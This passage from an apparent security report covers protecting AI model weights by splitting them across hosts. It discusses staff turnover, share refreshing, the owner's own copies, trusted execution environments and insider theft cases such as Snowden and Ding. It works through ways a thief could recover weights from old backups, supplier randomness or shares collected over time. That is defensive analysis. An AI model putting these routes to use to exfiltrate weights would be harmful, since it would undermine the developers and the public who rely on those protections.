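Thompson's job at Amazon may have given her general skill. A practitioner told KrebsOnSecurity (2019) that using Amazon's cloud takes a lot of specialized knowledge that is hard to learn. Thompson presumably learned some of it at work, but engineers at Amazon's customers learn it too. The published findings don't show that she knew any secret about Amazon's systems.

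The case is still worrying for split weights because one person used one method to get into dozens of organizations. Someone who learned of a common mistake at host A could exploit it at hosts B and C without having worked at either.

### How much data-center staff move

The *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) from Uptime Institute, a company that certifies data centers, found that competitors had hired staff away from 28% of operators, up from 25% in 2025. These figures are shares of operators, not of technicians who moved. More than half of the operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates, and many have raised pay for years, partly to recruit trained people from competitors.

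Turnover seems to be highest among junior staff at colocation sites. In Uptime Institute's *Staffing crisis persists as colos struggle to retain junior operators* (2025), 44% of colocation respondents named junior and mid-level operations staff among the roles with the highest turnover, compared with 27% at enterprises that run their own data centers. About half of the colocation respondents said that departing staff had typically stayed two years or less, while 29% of enterprise respondents said the same.

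Not everyone who leaves goes to a rival. In *Survey highlights industry staffing crisis*, Weinschenk (2025) thinks many of the longest-serving enterprise staff are retiring. The surveys also cover many power and cooling staff, who would not normally get a mark. Neither survey tracks moves between particular companies, so they can't show how often an administrator leaves one possible host for another.

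Even a few job moves a year can give several people access to more than one share. Suppose three hosts each have 20 people who can reach that host's share. Each year, four of the 20 at each host leave, and one of those four takes a similar job at one of the other two hosts. After three years, nine people have had access to two shares. If any two shares are enough to recover the weights, and the shares have never changed, each of the nine could have recovered the weights alone.

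### Why non-compete clauses don't solve this

A host could try to use a non-compete clause to stop its staff from joining another host. In such a clause, an employee promises not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. In the United States, whether the clause can be enforced depends on the state. Bloomberg Government's *Punching In* reports that federal courts blocked a nationwide ban that the Federal Trade Commission attempted in 2024, and that the Trump administration then stopped defending it. California, Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma ban these clauses, and Washington's ban takes effect on June 30, 2027.

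Florida's CHOICE Act, in force since July 2025, creates a presumption that certain non-competes are enforceable, according to Faegre Drinker's *Top 10 Noncompete Developments of 2025*. Foley & Lardner's *Noncompete Agreements in 2026* calls the law an exception to the national trend and notes that it applies to high earners.

Lawmakers most readily protect lower-paid workers from non-competes. Virginia, a major center of the data-center industry, used to ban non-competes only for workers earning less than the state's average wage, about $76,000 a year. Cooley's *US Noncompete Landscape* (2025) describes a much broader ban for agreements signed from July 2025, with a penalty of $10,000 per violation. McGreevy's *GOP firebrand Luna joins California Democrat Khanna in surprising push* (2026) reports that a bill introduced in Congress in October 2026 would ban non-competes nationwide for anyone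 earning under $100,000. Junior technicians, who seem to change jobs most often, are therefore among the hardest staff to bind with a non-compete.

An enforceable clause would still leave the model owner dependent on the host, because only the host, as the employer, can decide whether to sue. It would also do nothing about a drive the technician has already taken home. The owner would do better to let people move freely and make sure any share they take soon stops working.

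### How the hosts refresh their shares

Cryptographers worked out how to refresh shares in the 1990s. Ostrovsky and Yung (1991), in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, considered an attacker who moves from computer to computer while the defenders clean up the machines left behind. The attacker might eventually visit every machine but controls only a few at any one time. A technician who changes employers fits the same model but moves more slowly.

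Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues (1995) developed the idea into a practical scheme in *Proactive Secret Sharing*. The scheme divides time into periods. At the start of each period, the servers replace their shares with new shares of the same secret and erase the old ones, without reassembling the secret. An attacker therefore has to collect enough shares to recover the secret within a single period.

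Herzberg and colleagues build their shares from polynomials, but the additive shares in the earlier example are simpler to refresh. There, hosts A, B and C held 3, 9 and 6, which add up to a weight of 7 modulo 11. To refresh them, each host adds a random number, called a mask, to its share, and the masks must total zero modulo 11.

No host should know all the masks, so the hosts make them together. Each host picks three random pieces that total zero, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. A host's mask is the sum of the piece it kept and the two it received.

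| | Host A | Host B | Host C | Total modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces chosen by A | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Pieces chosen by B | 5 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Pieces chosen by C | 9 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Mask | 4 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Old share | 3 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| New share | 7 | 8 | 3 | 7 |

The weight is still 7, so the model works as before. Suppose a thief copied A's share before the refresh and B's and C's after it. The copied shares are 3, 8 and 3, which add up to 14 and leave a remainder of 3, not 7. The result is off by A's mask, which the thief doesn't know. The mask could be any number from 0 to 10, so the thief can't rule out any value for the weight.

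The technician who moved from A to B fails in the same way under the 2-of-3 arrangement, in which each host holds two of the three numbers. In March the technician copies 3 and 9 from A. In June the technician copies 8 and 3 from B, which held 9 and 6 before the refresh. The technician now has the old first number, the new third number and both versions of the second. Adding the three numbers gives 4 with the old second number and 3 with the new one, and every possible weight still fits the copied numbers.

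A faulty or dishonest host could send pieces that don't total zero. If A's pieces totaled 1, this weight would become 8 without anyone noticing. Herzberg and colleagues therefore include checks that let the other servers detect bad pieces. These checks suit a single secret, such as a cryptographic key, but would be very slow for a trillion weights, so an AI developer would need faster ones.

### Refreshing a trillion weights

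Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each stored as one 64-bit number, and three hosts hold shares that are all needed to reconstruct it. Each share takes up 8 terabytes, so the three take up 24 terabytes. Suppose also that the owner and each host have a connection of 10 gigabits per second and can use all of it.

| Who makes the masks | Data sent | Time to send it |
|---|---|---|
| The owner, who sends one to each host | 24 terabytes | 5.3 hours |
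| The hosts, by exchanging pieces | 48 terabytes | 3.6 hours |
| The hosts, from short shared keys | Less than a kilobyte | Almost none |

In the last method, each pair of hosts agrees on a fresh random key and expands it into a trillion numbers. One host adds these numbers to its share and the other subtracts them, so they cancel in the total. Each host has to generate 16 terabytes of numbers, which would take one processor core just over two hours at 2 gigabytes a second. A host could divide the work among many cores.

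The hosts have to use new keys for each refresh and delete them afterward, because someone who had A's old share and both of A's keys could calculate A's new share without getting into A again.

Each host also needs room for a second 8-terabyte share during the refresh. If A switched to its new share and B's server failed before B switched, the shares would no longer add up to the weights. The hosts should therefore keep the old shares until all three confirm that the new ones are ready. With the 2-of-3 arrangement, each host stores twice as much, and the first two methods send twice as much data.

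These numbers are large, but a monthly refresh would add very little to the data needed to run the model this way. If the key material in the FuseFSS test described earlier grew in proportion to model size, a model with a trillion weights would need 20 terabytes of it for just 64 tokens.

Frequent refreshes greatly reduce the risk from separate break-ins. In the earlier example, the chance of losing all three shares over three years without a refresh was about one in 345. Refreshing once a year reduces this to about one in 2,700, and refreshing monthly to about one in 360,000. These figures assume that each thief copies a share once and leaves. An intruder who stays at a host also gets every new share.

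Scheduled refreshes alone are not enough for job changes, because a technician could copy A's share on a Friday and start work at B on Monday, with no refresh in between. The hosts should also refresh the shares whenever someone with a mark leaves, before that person can start elsewhere. In the example with 20 people at each host, 12 leave each year, so this would add about one refresh a month. The owner would have to require each host to report departures promptly, including those of contractors' staff.

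### When refreshing fails

Refreshing can't help once a thief has collected enough shares from the same period. A host is more vulnerable during a refresh because it has both its old and its new share. Herzberg and colleagues therefore count a server that an attacker controls during a refresh as compromised in the periods before and after it.

Old backups are probably the easiest way for a real company to lose the protection of refreshing. Suppose all three hosts back up their shares in March and forget about the copies. A technician who works at each host in turn over the next five years can copy the three March backups and add 3, 9 and 6 to get 7, however often the hosts have refreshed since. If all three shares are necessary, one host can prevent this by destroying its March copy before anyone steals it. If any two are enough, at least two hosts must destroy theirs in time. A host can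 make old backups easier to destroy by encrypting each period's backups with a separate key and destroying the key when the period ends.

The hosts also have to refresh some material that doesn't look like a share, such as the random number s they use when multiplying by a weight x. They reveal x − s to each other, so anyone who knows that difference and recovers s can work out x. If the hosts refresh the shares of x but not those of s, a thief can collect the shares of s over time instead.

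Refreshing doesn't help against one person with simultaneous access to several hosts, such as a shared contractor's technician or someone who secretly holds jobs at two hosts on behalf of a foreign government. That person can copy all the shares they need between one refresh and the next. In the earlier formula, a contractor who could reach every host added a risk of 2% per year, or about 5.9% over three years. If the contractor can copy all the shares in one day, even weekly refreshes would barely change that risk.

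## The model owner, who sees every share

Refreshing the shares doesn't protect against the model owner's own staff, who may not need a share. The owner trains the model, so it has the complete weights before any host receives a share, and a thief who breaks in there can bypass the hosts. The owner also normally acts as the dealer, and in the earlier table of reach, one of its engineers could deploy code to all three hosts.

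The complete weights are also easier to copy out than the share in the earlier example. Developers commonly store weights as 16-bit numbers, so a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes, a quarter of the size of that share. Copying the model at one megabyte per second would take about 39 hours, compared with six and a half days for the share.

### From the training cluster to the hosts

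During training, the weights sit in the memory of many chips, each of which typically holds only part of the model, but an administrator of the whole cluster can reach all the parts. The training program also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model that let training resume after a crash. If it saves one every six hours for 90 days and nobody deletes any, the owner has 360 copies. A thief could take any checkpoint from the final week, since it would probably perform almost as well as the last one.

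More copies appear after training. One team trains the model further to follow instructions, another tests it for dangerous abilities, and interpretability researchers study its internal workings. Each team may load the complete weights on its own machines.

The dealer's program then reads the finished weights, draws random numbers and writes out the shares. For a few hours, one machine holds the weights, every share and all the random numbers. It may also leave temporary files behind. If the program generated A's and B's shares from short keys, an administrator at host C who obtained those keys could regenerate both shares without access to either host.

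The owner should encrypt each share before sending it, so that only the intended host can read it. After delivery, the owner probably still has logins at the hosts and a complete backup in case a host loses its share.

| Stage | What the owner holds | Who might copy the model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The weights, in the chips' memory | Cluster administrators; anyone who can change the training program |
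| Checkpoints | Many complete copies | Storage administrators; researchers with access to the files |
| Tuning and testing | Complete copies on several teams' machines | Members of those teams, unless they work through a restricted interface |
| Splitting | The weights, every share and the random numbers | Whoever runs the splitting machine |
| Delivery | Every share, until encryption | Whoever runs the transfer |
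| Operation | A backup, and often control of the software at each host | Backup administrators; release engineers |

The machine that splits the weights is an extra place to steal the model, which an owner with a single host wouldn't have. Backups are a more ordinary danger. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, warns that insecure backups may expose the weights, however well the running system protects them.

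### Why the hosts can't create the weights themselves

When the secret is a key, distributed key generation removes the need for a dealer. Each host picks a random number and keeps it private, and the key is the total. If three hosts pick 4, 8 and 5, the total modulo 11 is 6. Nobody learns the key, but the hosts can use it together because each already has a share.

This works because any random number will do as a key. A model's weights, however, have to be particular numbers. If a weight must be 7, hosts that pick their shares independently can't expect them to combine to give 7, so a person or computer that already has access to the weight has to adjust at least one share.

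The hosts could avoid a dealer by training the model on shares from the beginning. Training starts from random weights, which they could generate the same way as a key. They would then run every later step with secure multi-party computation (MPC), and the finished weights would exist only as shares.

Training this way would take an enormous amount of time and key material. In the FuseFSS test described earlier, two servers took 10.6 seconds to pass 64 tokens through a model with 8 billion weights. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token, because the program must also work backward through the model to calculate how to adjust each weight. At that speed, one pair of servers would need more than 150,000 years to train on 10 trillion tokens. The forward passes alone would use up 25 billion terabytes of key material. Larger batches and better hardware could reduce these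 figures a lot, but FuseFSS treats the weights as public, and hiding them would require more computation.

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are a less extreme way to keep staff from seeing the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner of a model with dangerous capabilities may want to isolate the weights from the start of training, so that even the owner can't read them directly. Their paper is about using finished models, so it doesn't explain how to build such a training system.

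The paper also lists what RAND's two highest security levels require of TEEs. A TEE must resist physical attacks, generate and store the encryption key for the weights itself, and run only code that was specified, audited and signed in advance. The first requirement is a problem for current products, since Intel and AMD exclude some physical attacks from what their technology is meant to stop.

### One developer with machines at several clouds

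An owner that rents a server from each of three clouds and installs its own software on all of them does not have three independent hosts. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an app that backs up users' secret keys by splitting each key between virtual machines at different clouds. No cloud can read a key, but the app's developer administers all the machines, so an attacker who steals the developer's login can collect every share of every key.

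One solution is to hand control of some servers to other organizations. For example, Firefox collects usage statistics through two servers, one run by Mozilla and the other by a nonprofit called ISRG. This separates control properly, but it is slow and expensive. Dauterman and colleagues report that the organizations in ISRG's projects have to debug and test together without a common release process. Meta built a similar system to measure advertising, and adding each new advertiser initially took months.

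Companies that store cryptocurrency for clients often split a signing key between several secure devices, so no device ever holds the whole key. In the services that Dauterman and colleagues surveyed, one company installs and maintains all the devices. This is convenient, but the client can't check that the company did so honestly. If the company locks itself out of the devices to protect against later break-ins, it also loses the ability to fix bugs.

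### A public log of the code

Dauterman and colleagues propose a way for one developer to run the whole system without free access to it. Each cloud runs a trusted execution environment (TEE), preferably from a different manufacturer, so that a flaw in one company's chips doesn't expose everything. The developer can also run one server of its own without a TEE.

Each TEE contains a small program that the developer can't change after installing it. This program runs the developer's application in a sandbox, which keeps the application from interfering with the program. To update the application, the developer signs the new code and sends it to each TEE. Before running the new code, the fixed program alerts users and sends them a hash, a short fingerprint of the code. It also adds the hash to a log that the developer can't edit or erase.

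Users and outside auditors can then compare the hashes from all the clouds with the source code, which the developer has to publish. If someone steals the developer's login, they can't read the data directly from the machines. They have to submit new code, which the log records permanently.

The researchers tested a prototype that signs messages with one share of a split key.

| Setup | Time per signature share | Increase |
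|---|---|---|
| Ordinary server | 10.2 milliseconds | – |
| Sandbox | 14.9 milliseconds | 46.1% |
| Sandbox inside a TEE | 15.8 milliseconds | 54.9% |

Most of the delay comes from the sandbox. The test used one Amazon server and one kind of TEE, so it didn't measure the delay from a mixture of TEEs. Signing a message also takes far less computation than running a language model. An AI developer would also have to extend the protection to GPUs, and three hosts could use processors from different manufacturers and still all depend on Nvidia's GPUs.

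The design has other limits, most of which Dauterman and colleagues state. It doesn't protect against bugs. It gives only limited protection against a malicious developer who can still send updates, because a backdoor in published code can be very hard to spot. For highly sensitive applications, they suggest that the developer consider giving up the ability to send updates.

An alert may also come too late. In this design, users learn about a bad update just before it runs, and someone then has to read the code and object. That may be enough to expose a dishonest developer, but leaked weights can't be recovered, so the TEEs would need to wait several days between announcing an update and running it. The owner might also be unwilling to publish the software that runs its best model. It could show the code to an outside auditor instead, but the auditor would have to be someone the release engineers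 couldn't influence.

The most important difference is who starts with the secret. In the key-backup example, users split their own keys, so the developer never needs to see one. Signal's recovery system also protects users' secrets. But an AI developer starts with the complete weights. The log and the TEEs could stop its engineers from collecting shares at the hosts, but they would not stop a researcher from copying a checkpoint.

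### The second dealer

Many MPC protocols need a second trusted dealer in addition to the party that splits the weights. This dealer supplies correlated randomness, meaning random numbers related in a specific way, such as s, t and their product st in the multiplication method described earlier.

*SSNet* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with both kinds of dealer. The company that owns the model splits the weights between the hosts, and a separate "trusted source" generates and distributes shares of constants that the computation needs. The researchers allow an attacker to control some of the hosts, but too few to recover the weights. They assume that the trusted source stays honest, which they note is a popular assumption in the field.

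How much this assumption matters depends on how the protocol uses the numbers. In the standard multiplication method, the secrecy of the weights depends almost entirely on it. When the hosts multiply by a weight x, they reveal x − s to each other, and the supplier knows s because it chose it. If the weight is 7 and s is 4, every host sees 3. If the supplier tells host A that s is 4, host A can add 3 and 4 to get the weight.

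One host and the supplier are therefore enough to recover the weights, even if the design requires all three shares. The same would be true with ten hosts. If the hosts don't encrypt their messages, the supplier may not need a host's cooperation, since someone who taps the cable between the hosts can see the 3.

The owner should give the supplier its own row in the table of reach and pair it with everyone who can see any one host's messages. If a technician at host A also has a login at the supplier, that technician is a risk group of one. A supplier that generates s from a short key is especially exposed, because a thief could take the key instead of terabytes of random numbers. The supplier should delete both the key and the numbers after use. Otherwise someone who recorded the hosts' messages could later combine them with the supplier's old files.

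The model owner could supply the random numbers itself, and it would learn nothing new about the weights because it already has them. But the machine that splits the weights can be offline most of the time, while a supplier has to produce new random numbers for as long as people use the model. An intruder who controlled the supplier's server and one host could recover the weights without touching any of the owner's checkpoints. With a host's help, the owner might also learn users' prompts in the same way, which would matter to customers who chose the service for privacy.

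The hosts can also produce the randomness together, which removes the need for a supplier but adds computation and messages to a system that is already very slow.

### A hidden recorder at OpenAI

Two recent criminal cases involve engineers at companies that develop frontier models. Neither concerns stolen weights.

In October 2026, US authorities charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder with encrypted contents on September 30 in the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI determined that it had been there since about September 28. The complaint alleges that Alfozan, who had worked at the company since July 2025, hid it there and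 had no authority to attend meetings in that room.

The charge is not espionage or theft of trade secrets. OpenAI said it had no indications that he had inappropriately accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data (ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug*, 2026). Prosecutors alleged contacts with the Saudi royal family (CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*). But Judge Alex Tse said when he granted release on a $1 million bond on November 24, "There is no spy story that we’re talking about right now" (The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*).

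The defense says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrong to assume the investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026) reports that the trial will begin in January 2027.

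A microphone could help a thief by picking up who holds which keys or when the company plans to move a model, though it can't record the model's weights. Two days was a short time for such a device to go unnoticed, but a thief copying at one megabyte per second would need only 39 hours to take a 70-billion-weight model.

The company's response also shows how hard it can be to cut off an insider quickly. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI restricted Alfozan's access to its systems and parts of the office, suspended his network access, put him on leave and took back his equipment. The company coordinated the timing of his dismissal with the FBI, and he left on October 9. Yet he allegedly entered the same conference room on October 5 to check on the recorder. It is unclear which restrictions were in force by then, or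 whether investigators wanted to see what he would do.

Former employees told Reuters that the incident didn't surprise them. In AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, five people say that anyone with access to the company's code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Most of the code was in one huge repository. Its complexity may once have discouraged thieves, but AI agents can now search through that much material. OpenAI replied that the repository doesn't contain model weights and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls.

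Keeping weights out of the code repository is sensible, but an engineer might still be able to steal the model without permission to read any checkpoint. This could happen if the program that splits the weights or runs the shares were in a widely accessible repository and the engineer could change it without review.

### Linwei Ding's files from Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files for much longer. From May 2022 to April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of AI trade secrets to his personal Google Cloud account, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While at Google he also negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and later founded his own company. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own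 computer. Authorities arrested him in March 2024.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In August, a judge threw out part of the conviction (Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026), acquitting him of espionage but upholding the theft convictions (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The evidence showed an "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" theft, which was not enough to prove that he had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. Ding is appealing (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

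A disorganized thief managed to upload files for about a year. A single transfer of 140 gigabytes of weights should be easier to notice than documents sent a few pages at a time. But someone with a year to work could send the weights out slowly, at less than 400 megabytes a day.

Refreshing the shares would not help in such a case. A complete checkpoint that an employee stole before the owner split the model would remain usable however often the hosts changed their shares.

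### What developers say about insiders

OpenAI told Reuters that it invests heavily in protecting itself against insiders, criminals and states. One source said that Thibault Sottiaux, the executive who recently took charge of securing its internal systems, had reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. OpenAI also has an insider-risk team, whose job includes keeping model weights from leaving the company. Zafar's undated article *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft*, citing The Information, says that OpenAI dismissed some of the team's members and confirmed the changes.

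These statements describe effort, but to fill in the table of reach, an outsider would need to know how many people can read the complete weights and whether any of them can do so alone.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest sealing weights even from their owner. A trusted execution environment (TEE) that released the weights only to approved code would stop an ordinary researcher or storage administrator from copying them. Their paper sets out design principles, and they describe this as something an owner "may wish" to do, so it isn't a promise that Anthropic will do it.

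### The owner's risk sets a floor

Splitting the weights can still protect them from the hosts. An administrator at one host can't steal the model alone unless a shared contractor or second dealer gives that person the other shares.

Splitting the weights can't reduce the chance of a theft at the owner. This chance works like q in the earlier formula for common causes, because it remains however many hosts the owner adds. The following invented figures use the same 5% yearly chance of theft at each host and assume that the hosts are otherwise independent.

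| Arrangement | Total risk if the owner's own risk is 1% | Total risk if the owner's own risk is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Complete weights at one host | 5.95% | 5.10% |
| Any two of three shares needed | 1.72% | 0.82% |
| All three shares needed | 1.01% | 0.11% |

If the owner's own risk is 1%, splitting the weights three ways cuts the total risk by a factor of almost six, but the owner then accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk. Money for a fourth host would be better spent on the owner's own security. If the owner has already reduced its own risk to 0.1%, the same three-way split cuts the total risk by a factor of about 45.

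This gives the owner a reason to secure its own copies before it looks for independent hosts.

### How to lower the floor

The simplest step is to keep fewer complete copies. The owner can delete most checkpoints once training succeeds, encrypt the rest and store them offline. It can have researchers work through a restricted interface that lets them study the model but not download it. In the earlier example of 40 people who could each reach everything, cutting the group to ten would reduce the yearly risk from 3.9% to about 1%.

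The owner could go further and delete every complete copy, leaving only the shares. But if all three shares were needed to reassemble the weights, the bankruptcy of one host could destroy the model. A 2-of-3 threshold would avoid this, but the owner would still have to reassemble the weights whenever it wanted to train the model further. It is probably more practical to keep one encrypted backup and split its key among several custodians.

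The owner can also split the weights inside a TEE, so that staff handle only encrypted files. The training system would encrypt the finished weights so that only an approved program in the TEE could read them. That program would generate the random numbers itself, calculate the shares, check which code the TEE at each host was running, and then encrypt each host's share for that TEE.

Splitting a model with a trillion weights would mean reading 2 terabytes and writing 24, which would take less than four hours at 2 gigabytes per second. The owner could do it on a single machine in a guarded room and keep the machine switched off the rest of the time. A physical attack on the TEE would be much harder there than in a rented cage. With sealed splitting, the owner still depends on whoever approves the program, and a checkpoint that someone copied earlier remains unprotected.

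If each host had its own release team, with credentials for that host only, planting malicious code at all three hosts would take three release engineers instead of one who can deploy to every host. The teams would also need separate login systems, because an administrator who can reset passwords for all of them could impersonate any of their members.

The teams are likely to share a code repository and a build system, the software that turns source code into a program the hosts can run. Someone who tampers with the build system could put the same backdoor into all three releases without changing the source code. To guard against this, each team can build the program itself and compare hashes with the other teams. Comparing hashes wouldn't reveal a backdoor in the source code, so each team should also review changes to the code before releasing them.

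The teams could update one host at a time, a few days apart. If someone noticed malicious code at host A, the owner could stop the release before it reached B and C, and then refresh the shares. This works only if the old and new versions can run together for those few days. If any two shares are enough to reconstruct the weights, the owner has to catch the problem before the second host is updated, rather than the third.

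All this would make updates slower, as ISRG found when it had to coordinate with other organizations. An owner willing to accept the delay could give up its logins altogether and let each host's staff install the software. Its release engineers would then lose their direct access to the shares, but they could still write code that leaked them. The hosts would therefore have to inspect each update before installing it.

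## Contract administrators who crossed compartments in government systems

Intelligence agencies have long faced a problem like the model owner's. They divide their secrets so that few employees can read more than a small part, but they need technicians to run the computers that hold all the parts, and many of those technicians work for contractors. In three American cases, contractors got past such divisions. None of the cases involved secret sharing, so they apply to split weights only by analogy.

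### Need to know, for readers and for administrators

In the United States, a Top Secret clearance doesn't entitle its holder to read every Top Secret document. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Harold T. Martin III* (2017), the indictment in one of the three cases, sets out the rules. A reader must hold a clearance, sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know", which means that their work requires the information. Agencies can also put especially sensitive material into compartments, which require extra permission. This practice, called compartmentation, limits how much any one reader can give away.

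Suppose one server holds satellite reports in compartment X and informants' reports in compartment Y. When an analyst with permission only for X tries to open a file from Y, the server checks the file's marking against the analyst's permissions and blocks access. An administrator has to back up the server, repair it and move its files to a new one. Unless the agency encrypts the files and keeps the keys elsewhere, the administrator can copy both compartments without knowing what either contains. Little more than training and the threat of prosecution prevents this. If X and Y were hosts, the analyst would have one mark in the table of reach and the administrator would have two.

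### What Edward Snowden could reach

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects electronic intelligence for the US government, gave journalists many classified documents. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) describes in detail how he got them.

BAE Systems hired Snowden to work on a CIA contract, and in August 2006 he joined the CIA itself as an entry-level technician. In 2009 he moved to Perot Systems, an NSA contractor that Dell bought that year. In early 2012 Dell placed him in Hawaii as a systems administrator for the NSA, under a support contract on which Dell was a subcontractor to CACI.

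His job included moving large numbers of files between internal servers. The committee dates his first mass downloads to July 2012. He took documents from the NSA's internal network and from a Top Secret network that the whole intelligence community uses, so he could also reach other agencies' classified web pages. He also used his administrator's privileges to search colleagues' personal drives. Those privileges didn't give him access to everything, and the committee says he asked several colleagues for their login credentials to get the rest.

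Snowden's copying didn't set off an alarm for unusual traffic, because moving files in bulk was his job. A fellow administrator noticed how much storage he was using and asked about it, but Snowden gave an explanation that fit his duties. Bulk transfers would also look ordinary at a host that runs a model on shares of its weights.

In March 2013 Snowden became an analyst for another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton. The new job let him read more documents, but his new desk lacked the kind of workstation he had used to remove them. According to the committee, he went back after hours to his old desk, in another NSA building 20 minutes' drive away. A table that listed only his current job would have missed his continued access to the old desk.

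He flew to Hong Kong in May. Booz Allen reported him to the NSA's security office on June 5, the day the first news article based on his documents appeared.

Parts of this account are in dispute. The committee called Snowden a "serial exaggerator and fabricator" and stressed that the downloads began two weeks after a quarrel with managers. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reported that Snowden and other critics vehemently denied the conclusions. An article in Common Dreams (2016) had already called the committee's short public summary "aggressively dishonest." Snowden went to Russia instead of standing trial, so no court had tested the evidence. The committee's staff didn't interview him, and they learned what his co-workers had said from officials who had read reports of the co-workers' interviews.

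The committee's figure of 1.5 million documents is an official estimate of what Snowden removed, not of what he gave to journalists. By August 2016 the press had published or cited fewer than 1,500 documents, less than 0.1% of that number. Snowden says he has not shared the full collection with anyone, but a senior Russian lawmaker said in 2016 that Snowden had shared intelligence with Russia.

Most of the dispute about him is over his motives, his honesty and the harm he did. The findings about what he could access come largely from employment records and the NSA's reconstruction of his activity. The NSA was not neutral, but it had little reason to exaggerate how much a contractor could see.

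### Harold Martin's seven employers

Harold Martin worked for at least seven private companies between December 1993 and August 2016, which assigned him to parts of the Defense Department and the intelligence community. In his plea agreement, *United States v. Harold T. Martin, III* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2019), he admitted that he began taking classified papers and files home in the late 1990s and never stopped. Investigators searched his house and car in Maryland on August 27, 2016.

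The indictment lists 20 of the documents. Thirteen came from the NSA, five from US Cyber Command (which runs military operations on computer networks), and one each from the CIA and the National Reconnaissance Office (which operates spy satellites). The oldest dated document is from August 1996 and the newest from ten days before the search.

Martin may have found material from the four agencies listed in fewer than four places, since agencies send each other documents and the court papers don't match each one to the workplace he took it from. The papers also don't describe him as an administrator. They do establish that a contractor took material home for well over 15 years while his employers changed.

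Martin pleaded guilty to one count of willfully retaining national defense information, and a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison in July 2019. According to Reuters' *NSA contractor sentenced to prison for huge theft of classified U.S. data* (2019), officials never found proof that he had shared anything.

A theft like this can still be a heavy burden on the government. Prosecutors said at the sentencing that the government often has to treat stolen material as compromised and change or abandon the programs involved, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*. Refreshing the shares after one is stolen would be a much smaller burden for a model owner.

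### Two brothers and the databases at Opexus

In a more recent case, the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a contractor that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. Prosecutors didn't name the company, but CyberScoop identified it as Opexus. The Record's *Twin brothers arrested*, citing Bloomberg, reported that both men had access to two Opexus products, one for agency audits and one for tracking public-records requests.

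The U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* summarizes the evidence at Sohaib's trial. On February 1, 2025, Muneeb asked him for the password of someone who had filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Sohaib got the password by querying the EEOC's database, and it then gave access to the person's email.

On February 18 the company discovered that Sohaib had a felony conviction and dismissed both brothers in an online meeting. Both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to access a government computer without authorization, among other crimes. They began attacking the company's systems immediately after the meeting and deleted about 96 databases of government information over several hours. The Record reported that some agencies permanently lost the records requests they had received in the previous few days.

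In May 2026 a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegal possession of a firearm. The court scheduled his sentencing for September 9, and he faces a maximum of 21 years. Muneeb faced broader charges. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter* lists conspiracy to destroy government records, taking information from the EEOC and stealing tax records. The announcement of his brother's conviction doesn't mention a verdict for him.

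The Department of Homeland Security and the EEOC had their own managers and security staff, but both entrusted data to the same contractor. If three hosts all used one contractor like this to run their servers, two of its employees might be able to reach every share.

The hours after the dismissal would have been enough time to steal a model. A 560-gigabyte share, the size in the earlier example, takes about seven and a half minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second, so a thief could copy three in under 25 minutes. If transfers were limited to one megabyte per second, the thief would get less than 4% of one share in six hours.

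Such a limit wouldn't stop anyone from deleting shares, as the brothers did with the databases. Even a 2-of-3 threshold wouldn't save the weights if one contractor's staff deleted the shares at two hosts, so the owner needs a backup that the contractor can't reach.

### The NSA's repairs, and what auditors found

In June 2013 the NSA began a program called Secure-the-Net, which grew to 40 measures against insiders. The House committee thought a few fairly simple changes would have greatly reduced what Snowden took or stopped him. It named automatically detecting misuse of download tools, disabling removable drives on machines that didn't need them, and requiring two people for any transfer to a removable drive. Congress later directed the NSA to apply a two-person rule to its most powerful administrators.

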